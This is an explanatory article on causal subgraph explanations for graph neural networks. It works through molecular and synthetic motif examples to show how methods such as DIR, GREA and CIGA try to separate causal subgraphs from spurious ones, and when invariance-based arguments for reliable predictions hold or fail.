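# Causal subgraph explanations of graph neural networks: do they make predictions reliable?

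## What is a causal subgraph explanation?

A causal subgraph explanation identifies the part of a graph that causes a graph neural network (GNN) to make a particular prediction about that graph. GNNs are machine-learning models that take graphs, or networks of connected things, as input. Banks use them to monitor transactions, and chemists use them to screen molecules.

A GNN makes predictions without giving reasons. Researchers have therefore built methods that explain a prediction afterwards, and models that produce an explanation along with the prediction. Most of these return a subgraph, which is a piece of the input, such as a few atoms in a molecule and the bonds between them. A "causal" subgraph can mean the piece that causes the label, rather than one that merely correlates with it, or the piece that causes the model's prediction. These can be different pieces of the same graph.

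### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. Both can have features. In a molecule, each atom is a node, each bond is an edge, and a node's feature records the atom's element, such as carbon, nitrogen or oxygen. In graph classification, a model receives a whole graph and returns one label for it. MUTAG, a dataset that GNN researchers often use, holds 4,337 molecules, each labeled by whether it causes mutations in a species of bacterium. A GNN trains on labeled molecules and then predicts the labels of new ones.

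In a graph neural network, every node starts with a list of numbers that encodes its features. The network then passes information along the edges in rounds. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) breaks each round into three steps.

1. For each pair of connected nodes, the model computes a message from the two nodes' current numbers and the type of connection between them.
2. Each node combines the messages from its neighbours into one, for instance by adding them up, so that their order makes no difference.
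3. A learned function takes the combined message and the node's old numbers and produces the node's new numbers.

In a nitro group, NO₂, attached to a ring of carbon atoms, the nitrogen has three neighbours, two oxygens and one carbon. After the first round, the nitrogen's numbers reflect all three. The carbon's numbers reflect the nitrogen but not the oxygens, which are two bonds away. The oxygens affect the carbon's numbers in the second round, through the nitrogen. After L rounds, an atom's numbers can depend only on the part of the molecule within L bonds of it. To classify the whole molecule, the model pools the numbers of all the atoms into a single list, and a last layer turns this list into a probability for each label.

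When a graph neural network classifies a molecule, it mixes information from every atom, so the final probability doesn't show which atoms mattered. A subgraph explanation is a subset R of the graph's nodes and edges, offered as the basis of the prediction. In one MUTAG molecule, the method of Ying and colleagues selected a carbon ring and the groups NH₂ and NO₂, which chemists already regarded as mutagenic.

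### Explaining afterwards, or building the explanation in

GNNExplainer, the method that produced this result, is a post-hoc explainer: a separate procedure that someone applies to a model after its training has ended. It leaves the model as it is and searches for a small subgraph that is informative about the model's prediction. The measure of "informative" is mutual information,

MI(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R),

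where Y is the model's predicted label and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The model is fixed, so H(Y) is a constant, and the search comes down to finding the R that leaves the model least uncertain when it receives R alone. A cap on the size of R keeps the method from returning the entire graph.

A molecule with 30 bonds has about a billion subsets of bonds, so trying every subgraph is impractical. GNNExplainer instead gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the weights together, step by step, to keep the predicted label probable and the total weight small. It then drops the edges with low weights, and the remaining subgraph is the explanation.

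Many post-hoc explainers have followed. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) reviews them and describes several other strategies. Some measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. Others look for the smallest change to the graph that would flip the prediction, and present that change as the explanation.

A self-explainable GNN needs no second procedure. It has two parts, an extractor e and a classifier g, and Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to Find them*, write the whole model as

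f(G) = g(e(G)).

The extractor takes the graph G and gives each node or edge a relevance score, usually between 0 and 1. The model keeps those with scores above a threshold, or the top few, to form the subgraph R = e(G). The classifier then makes its prediction from R. The extractor and classifier train together. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form of the training objective, in which the model maximizes the mutual information between R and Y, minus a penalty that keeps R concise.

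This looks almost the same as the formula for GNNExplainer, where Y is the model's prediction. But when a self-explainable model is trained, Y is the label in the dataset, which is a fact about the molecule.

Built-in explanations deserve some of the extra trust people tend to give them, because they are a step in the computation rather than a reconstruction of it, but they deserve less than one might expect. Tai and colleagues fed several self-explainable models their own explanations as inputs. If R held everything needed for the prediction, the extractor should have selected R again. Instead, it often dropped some edges or added others, mostly edges that play no part in the known correct answer.

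### The motif and the base

Real molecules are poor test cases for ideas about causes because nobody can be sure what the right answer is, so researchers also build synthetic graphs where the answer is known. Ying and colleagues attached 80 small "houses", each a square of four nodes with a fifth as the roof, to random points of a larger network, and checked whether GNNExplainer could find them. *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents Spurious-Motif, a dataset of 18,000 synthetic graphs for testing shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label well in the training data without causing it.

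Each graph in the dataset joins a motif (a house, a cycle or a crane) to a base (a tree, a ladder or a wheel). The task is to identify the motif, so the base is irrelevant to the label. In the training data, however, motif and base are correlated. In the most skewed version, 90% of the houses are attached to trees, 5% to ladders and 5% to wheels, and the other two motifs are each mostly attached to a different base, for example cycles to ladders and cranes to wheels. In the test data, each motif is attached to a random base.

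Suppose a model learns to ignore the motif and predict "house" for every tree, "cycle" for every ladder and "crane" for every wheel. It will be right on 90% of the training graphs but only a third of the test graphs, which is no better than chance.

A structural causal model states exactly what is going on here. As Ma (2024), in *A Survey of Out-of-distribution Generalization for Graph Machine Learning*, defines it, such a model consists of variables together with equations that say which variables directly determine which. Some of the variables come from outside and have no equation. Call the motif C, for the causal subgraph, and the base S, for the spurious subgraph. G is the whole graph and Y the label. The last variable is E, the environment, meaning the conditions under which someone collected the data. The model then reads:

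- G is C joined to S.
- Y depends on C and on nothing else.
- C and S each depend on E, plus chance.

In the diagram, arrows run from C and S to G, from C to Y, and from E to both C and S. There is no arrow from S to Y.

To see what E does, suppose the training set pools graphs from three suppliers. One supplies mostly houses on trees, another mostly cycles on ladders, and the third mostly cranes on wheels. A tree then suggests the first supplier, and therefore a house, so the base predicts the label without influencing it. Wu and colleagues also allow for simpler arrangements, in which C and S are independent or C influences S directly. In their own dataset, C influences S directly, because the program picks a motif first and then draws a base with probabilities that depend on the motif. In all these cases, the base gives no further information about the label once the motif is known.

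For molecules, Wu and colleagues suggest reading C as the functional groups, such as NO₂, and S as the carbon structure that carries them. The environment might be a laboratory that works on one family of compounds. The diagram is a hypothesis for molecules, because their labels, unlike those in Spurious-Motif, don't come from a rule that somebody wrote.

### Seeing a tree and attaching a tree

Interventions give the easiest way to state the difference between a clue and a cause. Intervening on a variable means setting it from outside, so that its usual causes no longer act on it. Setting S to the value s is written do(S = s).

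*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses Judea Pearl's lawn sprinkler example to show how observing a variable differs from setting it. The season affects how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains, and both the sprinkler and the rain make the pavement slippery. Someone who sees that the sprinkler has run for ten minutes learns something about the season, and therefore about how much rain has fallen on the pavement. Someone who turns the sprinkler on for ten minutes learns nothing about the season from doing so. In the causal diagram, turning it on deletes the arrow from the season to the sprinkler and leaves every other arrow in place.

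The motif example works the same way, and the numbers are easy to get. Assume that the three motifs are equally common. Collect all the training graphs that have a tree as their base, and 90% of them turn out to be houses:

P(Y = house | S = tree) = 0.9.

Now take every graph in the training set, cut off its base and attach a tree. The motifs are what they were, so a third of the graphs are houses:

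P(Y = house | do(S = tree)) = 1/3.

That is the same figure as before the bases were changed. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that intervening on S leaves the probabilities of the labels unchanged, as long as S does not influence C. Intervening on C can change them. For example, if we put a house on every base, every label becomes "house". This is what it means to say that the motif, and not the tree, causes the label.

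### Causes of the label and causes of the output

The diagram describes how graphs get their labels and does not include a GNN. A trained GNN is a second causal system that takes a graph as input and outputs a prediction, so we can also ask which part of the graph causes the prediction.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) made this distinction for explanations in general in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They treat an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output, and stress that this does not imply anything about how the corresponding features are related in the world outside the computer. In their simplest example, two inputs can each be 0 or 1 and are always equal in the data. The function returns the first input and ignores the second. When both are 1, learning the second input's value raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, because it reveals the first. A method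 based on this kind of conditioning splits the credit equally, giving 1/4 to each input. Setting the second input to 1 while letting the first vary as it usually does leaves the expected output at 1/2, so a method based on intervening gives the first input the full 1/2 and the second nothing. Janzing and colleagues conclude that intervening is the right way to find out what an algorithm depends on.

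We can apply both questions to the model that has learned "tree means house", with a house on a tree as its input. The model correctly predicts "house". We then replace one piece at a time.

| Input graph | True label | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| House on a tree | house | house |
| House on a wheel | house | crane |
| Cycle on a tree | cycle | house |

Exchanging the base changes the model's output but not the label, while exchanging the motif changes the label but not the output. So the house subgraph causes the label, the tree subgraph causes the model's output, and the two share no nodes. The first row does not show this.

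The phrase "the causal subgraph of this prediction" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean the subgraph that determines the label in the task, here the house, or the subgraph the model relies on, here the tree. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) use separate terms for the two in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*. An explanation is plausible if it matches the true invariant subgraph, and faithful if it shows what the model relies on. They test faithfulness in two ways. An explanation is sufficient if changes to the rest of the graph leave the output as it was, and necessary if changes to the explanation alter the output. With the exchanges in the table, the tree passes both tests and the house fails both.

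The two claims also require different evidence. We can find out what causes the model's output by editing the input and rerunning the model as often as we like. Finding out what causes the label requires knowledge of the world. For example, a chemist might have to make the altered molecule and test it on the bacteria.

Common benchmarks blur the difference between plausibility and faithfulness. Ying and colleagues score an explainer by how well the edges it marks as important match the planted motif, and Wu and colleagues also score their model's selections against the motif. These scores measure plausibility, and they are evidence of faithfulness only if the GNN really uses the motif. That assumption is fair when the motifs sit at random places in one large network, but doubtful when 90% of the houses come with trees. An explainer that correctly reported a model's reliance on trees would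 get a poor score. Nerini and colleagues object to such tests because a model may have learned patterns that differ from the rule behind the labels, and they hold that an explanation must then reflect the model. Others think that whether an explanation should reflect the model or the data depends on its use. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues this for feature attributions, with two applications to real data.

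Supporters of causal subgraph explanations hope to avoid choosing between the subgraph that causes the label and the one that causes the model's output by making them the same. If the extractor finds C and the classifier gets only C, then the part that causes the label also causes the output. Predictions should also be more reliable, since the relationship between C and the label is supposed to stay the same when the environment changes. Wu and colleagues make this case, and Ma's survey compares 28 methods that use causal or related ideas to help graph models handle changed data. Critics doubt that the plan can be carried out. The training data may fit several candidates for C equally well. Exchanging the base is easy when a program has joined two separate pieces, but much harder in a real molecule. The extractor also has to process the whole graph before it selects a subgraph, so its choice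 can carry information from the parts it leaves out. In 2026 Azzolin and colleagues exploited this to train models that classified the sentiment of sentences about as accurately as ordinary models, but gave explanations consisting of punctuation marks.

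## Why should causal structure keep predictions reliable when the data change?

The case for causal subgraphs rests on an argument about distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model trains on and the data it meets in use. A model that has learned "tree means house" fails once the bases change, but one that has learned to recognize the house should not, because nothing about the house has changed. In full, the argument runs like this:

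1. Each graph contains a part C that determines its label, apart from chance, and a model can find C in the graph.
2. A change of environment doesn't alter how C produces the label, so the probability of each label given C, written P(Y | C), is the same everywhere.
3. The relation between S, the rest of the graph, and the label does differ between environments. It may weaken or reverse in environments that the training data don't cover.
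4. A predictor that uses S can therefore do much worse in a new environment than in training, while the best predictor from C alone keeps the error rate it had.
5. So, of all predictors, the one that uses only C has the smallest error in the worst environment.

A feature is invariant if its relation to the label is the same in every environment. According to the argument, C is invariant and S is not. The argument is about prediction, but it also gives a reason to want causal explanations, since they would show a chemist the part of the molecule that makes the prediction reliable.

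### Two-piece graphs

*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of graphs simple enough that the argument can be checked with arithmetic. Each graph has one of two equally common labels and joins two subgraphs, C and S, each of which comes in one version per label. The version of C doesn't match the graph's label with probability α, and the version of S doesn't match it with probability β. Only β varies between environments. The family adapts a construction from *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021), which used two bits instead of two subgraphs.

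Suppose each graph is labeled "house" or "cycle". C is the motif and S is the base, with trees standing for "house" and ladders for "cycle". Unlike in Spurious-Motif, the motif does not always match the label. With α = 0.25, a quarter of the graphs labeled "house" contain a cycle motif.

Now set β = 0.15 in the training data. Predicting from the motif gives 75% accuracy, and predicting from the base gives 85%. Using both pieces doesn't improve on 85%. When they disagree, the base is more likely to be right, so the most accurate rule is to follow the base every time. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average error on the training data, and here that means learning the shortcut. Here is what happens to the two predictors as β changes:

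| β in the new environment | Accuracy from C | Accuracy from S |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 75% | 95% |
| 0.15 (training) | 75% | 85% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.50 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 75% | 10% |

The causal predictor is more accurate than the shortcut only when β exceeds 0.25. If β rises from 0.15 to 0.2, the shortcut becomes less reliable but is still five percentage points more accurate than the motif. If β falls to 0.05, the shortcut's lead is 20 points.

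No rule has higher worst-case accuracy than the causal predictor if the range of environments includes β = 0.5. There the base is unrelated to the label, so no rule can be right more than 75% of the time, and predicting from C is right 75% of the time in every environment. But if β always stays between 0.05 and 0.2, the base is right at least 80% of the time, so it is more accurate than the motif even in the base's worst environment. Whether to prefer the causal predictor therefore depends on how much the data might change.

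Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) proved a similar but more general result in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*. If some set of features has the same relation to the target in every task, then the best predictor from those features minimizes the worst squared error over all distributions that share the relation. They also compared average errors in a linear model where one extra feature is an effect of the target, and the strength of that effect varies at random between tasks. If the strengths are centered on zero, the invariant predictor does at least as well on average as one trained on the pooled data with all features. If they are centered on another value, this holds only when they vary enough, and the pooled predictor can have lower average error when they vary little.

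According to Bühlmann's *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018), when shifts in a linear model have limited strength, the predictor with the smallest worst-case error is a compromise between ordinary regression and full invariance. The right compromise depends on how strong a shift one wants protection against, and the causal predictor is the unique best choice only when the shifts are drastic. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) credits Nicolai Meinshausen with a proof for the linear case in which environments can intervene on every variable except Y, with arbitrary strength.

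### From economics to graphs

In the 1940s the economist Trygve Haavelmo observed that a model which predicts a quantity from its direct causes keeps working when someone intervenes on the other variables, a property now called invariance. According to Bühlmann, for about seventy years researchers only reasoned from causes to invariance. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) reversed this by looking for invariance to find causes.

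Their method, invariant causal prediction, needs a list of candidate variables and data from several environments. It works in three steps:

1. For each subset of the variables, test whether the distribution of Y given that subset is the same in all environments.
2. Discard the subsets that fail.
3. Report only the variables that appear in every remaining subset.

As long as no environment intervenes on Y itself and no hidden variable interferes, the true set of direct causes should pass the second step. Any variable that appears in every set that passes must then be a cause. The user can limit the chance of a false report to, say, 5%, but the method then often reports very little. Bühlmann describes a test on 6,170 yeast genes, with 160 measurements from normal yeast and 1,479 from strains that each lacked one gene. The method found eight significant effects in the whole genome, and the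 deletion experiments confirmed six of them as strong effects.

A list of candidate variables doesn't help with images, because the variables are pixels and no single pixel makes something a cow. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses a neural network to compute features from the pixels, and requires that the same classifier be optimal for those features in every training environment.

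The two-piece graphs show why this should remove the shortcut. Take two training environments, with β = 0.1 and β = 0.2. Graphs with a tree base are labelled "house" 90% of the time in the first and 80% in the second, so no single classifier that uses the base can give the right probabilities in both. Graphs with a house motif are labelled "house" 75% of the time in both. Pooling the two datasets gives 85% for a tree base and hides the difference between environments. This is why Arjovsky and colleagues object to shuffling data from different sources before training.

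"Invariant Risk Minimization" tests its method on images of handwritten digits, where the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9 and 25% of the labels are flipped. Each image is red or green, and the color disagrees with the label 20% of the time in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test. A model trained the ordinary way reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. A model trained with invariant risk minimization reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A model that saw only gray images reached 73.0% in the test, and the best possible invariant model would reach 75%.

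This is good evidence for the idea in a case where the environments are known and the shift is a complete reversal. The practical algorithm is less dependable because it uses a weaker condition than the definition. It checks only that multiplying the model's output by a constant would not reduce the error in any training environment. Kamath and colleagues found two-piece settings where this condition is too weak. They set α = 0.1, trained on environments with β = 0.2 and β = 0.25, and computed the squared-error loss at β = 0.9. The loss was 0.18 for the truly invariant predictor, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the weaker condition, which produced a model that relied on the spurious piece even more than ordinary training did. Adding more training environments with β below 0.28 would not have changed the result.

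In 2022, researchers brought the idea to graph explanations. Wu and colleagues built on the work of Bühlmann and Arjovsky. In *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explicitly aimed to minimize a GNN's error in the environment where that error is highest. Both groups choose a subgraph instead of choosing variables.

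That makes the problem harder. A gene has the same name in every yeast sample, but the causal part of a molecule is a different set of atoms each time, so the model has to learn to find it. Environment labels are also scarce, because assigning them to graphs takes expert knowledge. Of the 28 methods that Ma compares, only one assumes that the environments are known. The others lack the information that the earlier methods relied on, so they need other assumptions to identify C.

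### Two ways for the base to predict the label

Chen and colleagues' 2022 paper distinguishes two structural causal models. In both, C determines the label. They differ in where S comes from.

In the *fully informative* case, S depends on C and the environment. In Spurious-Motif, for example, the base adds no information about the label once we know the motif. Accuracy and invariance don't conflict here, because with unlimited data a model could predict as well from C alone as from the whole graph, in every environment. It may still learn the shortcut if training data are limited and trees are easier to recognize than houses.

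In the *partially informative* case, S depends on the label and the environment, so the base provides information about the label even when the motif is known. The two-piece graphs are an example. With α = 0.25 and β = 0.15, a graph with a cycle on a tree has a 25% probability of being labeled "house" based on the motif alone. The tree raises this to 65%, because it is evidence that the motif and label disagree. This evidence is reliable as long as β stays the same, and a model that ignores it loses ten percentage points of accuracy.

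In a linear example from Arjovsky and colleagues, a variable X₁ causes Y, with some noise, and Y causes X₂, with less noise. When the noise in Y has variance 10, the best regression on both variables gives X₁ a weight of 0.09 and X₂ a weight of 0.91. When the variance is 20, the weights are 0.05 and 0.95. Regression on X₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both cases. If someone sets X₂ to a million, any predictor that gives X₂ substantial weight becomes useless.

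Real graphs could be of either kind. If one laboratory happens to build its nitro compounds on a particular carbon skeleton, the skeleton occurs with the functional group, as in the fully informative case. The other case could arise in a social network where the label is "fraudulent account", because other users may cut their ties to an account after its exposure. The missing edges are then an effect of the label, so they predict it very well in old data but badly for an account that nobody has caught yet. Chen and colleagues warn that methods designed for one case can fail badly in the other, so the difference matters when choosing a method.

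### Whether environments leave the mechanism alone

The argument relies heavily on the assumption that P(Y | C) is the same in every environment. Peters and colleagues secure this by excluding environments with interventions on Y. Arjovsky and colleagues build it into their definition of a valid environment, which must preserve the expected value of Y given its direct causes. They allow other drastic changes, even switching off the Sun. But the guarantee covers only environments that meet the condition, and nobody can check in advance that the next one will.

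Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can test whether a relation is the same across the training tasks, but not whether it will hold in a task for which they have no labels. They think nothing useful can be proved about a new task without assuming that the relation holds there, or something similar.

The assumption could fail for molecules. Suppose a second laboratory tests compounds on bacteria at a higher dose, and some molecules that caused no mutations in the first laboratory's test now do. Their structure is the same, so the environment has affected the label directly. A model that had found exactly the right functional groups would still get these molecules wrong.

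When environments act directly on Y, invariant causal prediction at least avoids naming false causes. Bühlmann explains that, under a standard technical condition and with enough data, every subset of variables fails the test, so the method reports no causes. Many graph models can't return an empty result. The extractor of Wu and colleagues, for example, keeps a fixed share of the edges, such as 40%, so it presents a subgraph whether or not an invariant one exists.

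The error rate can change even when P(Y | C) is stable. Kamath and colleagues construct a feature that can be −1, 0 or 1, where 0 gives no information about the label. The relation between feature and label never changes, but the predictor has a larger error in environments with more zeros. Similarly, if a model is nearly always right about nitro groups but can only guess about some rarer group, its error could grow in a collection where the rarer group is common.

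So the causal predictor has the same error everywhere if the distribution of C is also constant, or if, as in the two-piece graphs, every version of C is equally reliable. Without a further condition like these, the claim doesn't follow. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) proves that when several stable features are available, using all of them doesn't always minimize the worst-case error. It proposes estimating the worst-case error for each subset and choosing the subset with the lowest estimate.

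### Whether the graph contains the whole cause

The argument also assumes that the graph contains everything, apart from chance, that determines the label. Suppose again that dose matters, and that laboratories specializing in nitro compounds tend to use high doses. Suppose also that a nitro compound causes mutations 90% of the time at a high dose and 50% of the time at a low one. If 90% of the nitro compounds in the training data were tested at the high dose, 86% of them will be labeled "mutagenic". If new data come mostly from low-dose laboratories, with only 10% tested at the high dose, the figure drops to 54%. The chemistry is the same and the nitro group is still a cause, but P(Y | C) has changed because the mix of doses changed and the molecular graph does not record dose.

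In this example, dose is a hidden confounder, a variable outside the data that influences the label and is also associated with the supposed cause. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) shows that in linear models with hidden confounders, the distribution of the label given its observed causes is no longer invariant. Some weaker forms of invariance still hold, provided there is no intervention on the label. Bühlmann notes that even then, the variables that invariant causal prediction selects will, with high probability, influence the label at least indirectly.

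Even if the graph contains the whole cause, a GNN may be unable to extract it. In the 2022 causal model of Chen and colleagues, C is strictly speaking a hidden variable. One process turns C into a subgraph, another joins that subgraph to the rest of the graph, and the GNN receives only the result. To recover C, the GNN has to undo both steps, usually without knowing which environment the graph came from.

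### Invariant features that are not causes

Causes of the label are invariant under the right conditions, but not every invariant feature is a cause. The simplest exception occurs when the environments don't differ enough. If β is 0.15 in every training environment, the base passes any test of invariance that the motif passes. Peters and colleagues point out that with identical environments and normally distributed variables, every subset of the variables is invariant. A model that uses no features and always makes the same guess can also be invariant, but it isn't very useful.

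Effects of the label can also be invariant, as long as no environment interferes with how they arise. The method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues chooses the invariant subset of features that predicts best, even if some of those features are not causes. This is sensible when the goal is accurate prediction, and they argue that using only proven causes gives very poor predictions. For example, when all tasks are identical, invariant causal prediction uses no features, while their method uses all of them. But someone who reads the selected features as an explanation of why the label is what it is would be misled.

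The "causal" piece of a two-piece graph, C, is formally an effect of the label. Chen and colleagues draw the label first and then choose a C that agrees with it 75% of the time. Kamath and colleagues note that drawing C first and then flipping the label a quarter of the time gives the same distribution of data.

The direction of causation between C and the label matters under a different kind of shift, one that changes how common the cause is. Suppose that C causes the label and house motifs become rare. A graph with a house motif still has a 75% probability of being labeled "house". Now suppose that the label causes C, and the share of graphs labeled "house" falls from 50% to 10%. Most house motifs now come from graphs labeled "cycle", so the probability that a graph with a house motif is labeled "house" falls to 25%, although it was 75% in every training environment.

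This gap would disappear if the environments included every valid intervention. Arjovsky and colleagues state that three conditions are then equivalent: a predictor is invariant, it uses only the direct causes of Y, and it has the smallest worst-case error. Training sets come from only a handful of environments, so researchers usually need knowledge of the subject to decide which way causation runs. A molecule has its structure before anyone tests it on bacteria, so in mutagenicity data causation runs from the structure to the test result. But a tumor causes the shadow on an X-ray, so a model that predicts biopsy results from X-rays is inferring a cause from its effect.

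## How do methods search for the causal subgraph?

Most methods that search for the causal subgraph are self-explainable GNNs. With ordinary training, the extractor could select the tree instead of the house, so these methods need another signal to separate C from S.

*Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization* (2025) states a goal that many of these methods share. Written for an extracted subgraph R, it is

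maximize MI(R; Y), with R independent of E.

In other words, R should be as informative as possible about the label and contain no information about the environment. The second requirement can be too strict. In the example of the three suppliers, one supplier sells mostly houses, so even the motif depends on E and fails the requirement, although it is the correct subgraph. Chen and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem by assuming that the environment influences S but not C.

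Since E is usually missing from the data, each method replaces the condition on E with something it can compute. Two examples show what these replacements depend on. The motif always determines the label in Spurious-Motif, while the base is the better predictor in the two-piece graphs with α = 0.25 and β = 0.15.

### DIR, step by step

Wu and colleagues call their method DIR, for "discovering invariant rationales", where a rationale is an extracted subgraph. DIR takes graphs and labels as input, without environments. It creates variety by pairing each rationale with what remains of other graphs. One round of training has seven steps:

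1. A GNN computes a list of numbers for every node. To score an edge, the model multiplies the lists of its two nodes number by number, adds up the products, and applies the sigmoid function σ, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
2. The extractor keeps the fraction r of edges with the highest scores. These edges form the rationale, and the others form the remainder.
3. The remainders go into a memory bank. In the published algorithm, these are the remainders of the current batch, the set of graphs that the model processes together.
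4. A second GNN encodes rationales and remainders separately. One classifier scores each label from the rationale, and another scores each label from the remainder.
5. The model pairs every rationale with every remainder in the bank. For each label, it multiplies the rationale's score by σ of the remainder's score. The correct answer is the label of the graph that supplied the rationale.
6. For each remainder s, the average loss over all the rationales is the risk R(s). The model adjusts the extractor, the second GNN and the rationale's classifier to reduce the mean of R(s) + λ × the variance of R(s).
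7. The remainder's classifier trains separately to predict the label of the graph that its remainder came from, so it learns the shortcut.

After training, the model returns the rationale and a prediction from the rationale alone.

Training graphs in Spurious-Motif have about 36 edges on average. Wu and colleagues set r = 0.25 for this dataset, so the extractor keeps nine edges from a 36-edge graph. If that graph is a house attached to a tree, the house has only six edges, so even the best possible rationale includes three edges from outside the house.

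Suppose the extractor has found the house, and the rationale's scores are 2 for "house" and 1 each for "cycle" and "crane". By themselves, these scores give "house" a probability of 58%. Suppose also that the other classifier has learned the shortcut. It gives a tree a score of 2 for "house" and −2 for the other labels, and it links ladders to "cycle" and wheels to "crane" in the same way. The joint predictions are:

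| Remainder paired with the house | Probability of "house" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 72% | 0.33 |
| Ladder | 26% | 1.33 |
| Wheel | 26% | 1.33 |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right label. The pairing with the tree has a low loss, so the model learns mostly from the pairings with the ladder and the wheel, where the shortcut is wrong. To lower the loss on those pairings, the rationale has to favor "house" much more strongly. If its score for "house" were 20 instead of 2, the pairing with the wheel would give "house" a probability of 75%.

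In this example, nearly all of the total comes from the mean of the three losses. The mean is 1.00 and the variance is 0.22. Wu and colleagues set λ = 0.01 here, so the variance adds only 0.002. It can add even less in a full batch, because each R(s) is an average over all the rationales. If the batch also contains a cycle on a ladder and a crane on a wheel, with scores to match, each remainder lowers the loss for one rationale and raises it for two. The three risks are then equal, and the variance is zero. Wu and colleagues did, however, get better results with the variance term than without it.

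They prove that the true predictor minimizes both the mean and the variance if S does not cause C. If exactly one subgraph qualifies as C, the true predictor is the only one that does this. If several qualify, they would prefer the smallest, but finding it can take exponential time, so they fix r instead.

DIR also needs C and S to be separable. Wu and colleagues describe a graph made of several houses joined in a ring, where the ring is the spurious feature. Cutting out the ring may also damage the houses. In addition, the memory bank holds only remainders from the training data, so a star-shaped base that first appears in the test data could still mislead the model.

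For Spurious-Motif, Wu and colleagues decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on a validation set in which motif and base were unrelated. Such a set exposes shortcuts, but a chemist with data from only one laboratory wouldn't have one.

The most important assumption is in step 5, where the label stays with the rationale. If the extractor selects the tree, DIR pairs it with other graphs' motifs, and the label is still "house" 90% of the time. DIR selects the motif over the tree in Spurious-Motif only because the motif predicts the label every time. In the two-piece graphs, the base predicts the label better than the motif does, so the same procedure favors the base. Chen and colleagues conclude that DIR is not guaranteed to generalize to new environments in either the fully or the partially informative case.

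### Recombination as extra training data

*Graph Rationalization with Environment-based Augmentations* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduces GREA, a method that recombines graphs to make up for having too few of them. One of the paper's datasets covers only 595 polymers, recording how easily oxygen passes through each. GREA pairs each rationale in a batch with the remainder of every other graph, so a batch of 32 graphs gives 992 additional examples.

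GREA scores nodes instead of edges. It gives each node a number m between 0 and 1, the probability that the node belongs to the rationale. A second GNN processes the whole graph and computes a vector h for each node. The rationale's vector is the sum of m × h over all nodes, and the remainder's vector is the sum of (1 − m) × h. GREA combines the rationale of one polymer with the remainder of another by adding their vectors.

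The model then has to predict the first polymer's property both from the rationale's vector alone and from the sum. A penalty keeps the average of m close to a chosen value, which controls the size of the rationale. The loss has no variance term.

Adding vectors is fast and avoids the need to decide which atoms of two polymers to bond. But GREA's second GNN has already passed messages through the whole graph, so a selected atom's vector also contains information about its unselected neighbors. In DIR, the second GNN receives only the rationale's edges. Liu and colleagues consider GREA's extra context an advantage for prediction, but it makes a rationale weaker evidence that the model used only the highlighted atoms.

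In a comparison on three polymers, GREA's rationales highlighted non-aromatic rings and methyl groups, which earlier chemical research links to high oxygen permeability. DIR's rationales highlighted double-bonded oxygens, ethers and nitrogen atoms, which the same research links to low permeability, and DIR's permeability predictions were too high. These examples make GREA's rationales more plausible, but three are too few to establish how often it finds the right groups.

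GREA, like DIR, gives each recombined graph the label of the graph its rationale came from. Recombination trains the model to ignore the remainder, but does little to remove a shortcut from the rationale. In 2023, Chen and colleagues proved that generating environments in this way can fail to identify the causal subgraph C without further assumptions.

### Comparing graphs with the same label

CIGA (Chen et al., 2022) looks for what graphs with the same label have in common. If two graphs from different environments have the same C, their causal subgraphs should be similar even if the rest of the graphs is not. Since C is unknown, CIGA uses the label instead.

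The first version of CIGA assumes that all causal subgraphs have the same known size. Among subgraphs up to that size, the extractor looks for an R that maximizes MI(R; R′ | Y), where R′ is the subgraph it extracts from another graph with the same label Y. The model also maximizes MI(R; Y).

Computing this mutual information exactly is expensive, so CIGA uses contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar representations to some pairs of inputs and different ones to others. For a house on a tree, it takes one other graph labeled "house" and several graphs with other labels. With φ for the similarity of two representations, it maximizes

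log [ e^φ(R, R′) / ( e^φ(R, R′) + Σ e^φ(R, Rᵢ) ) ],

where the sum covers the subgraphs Rᵢ from the graphs with other labels. The value rises when R resembles R′ more and the others less.

In Spurious-Motif, two graphs labeled "house" always have the same motif but have the same base 81.5% of the time (0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.815), so selecting the motif gives the closer match. In the two-piece graphs, two graphs with the same label have the same motif 62.5% of the time and the same base 74.5% of the time, so selecting the base gives the closer match.

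Chen and colleagues exclude the second case by assuming that H(C | Y) ≤ H(S | Y), meaning that C varies no more than S among graphs with the same label. In the two-piece graphs, H(C | Y) is 0.81 bits and H(S | Y) is 0.61 bits, so the assumption is false for them. It is also hard to check, because we can't compute the two quantities without knowing which part is C. GALA, from the group's 2023 paper, uses a different assumption about the strengths of the two correlations.

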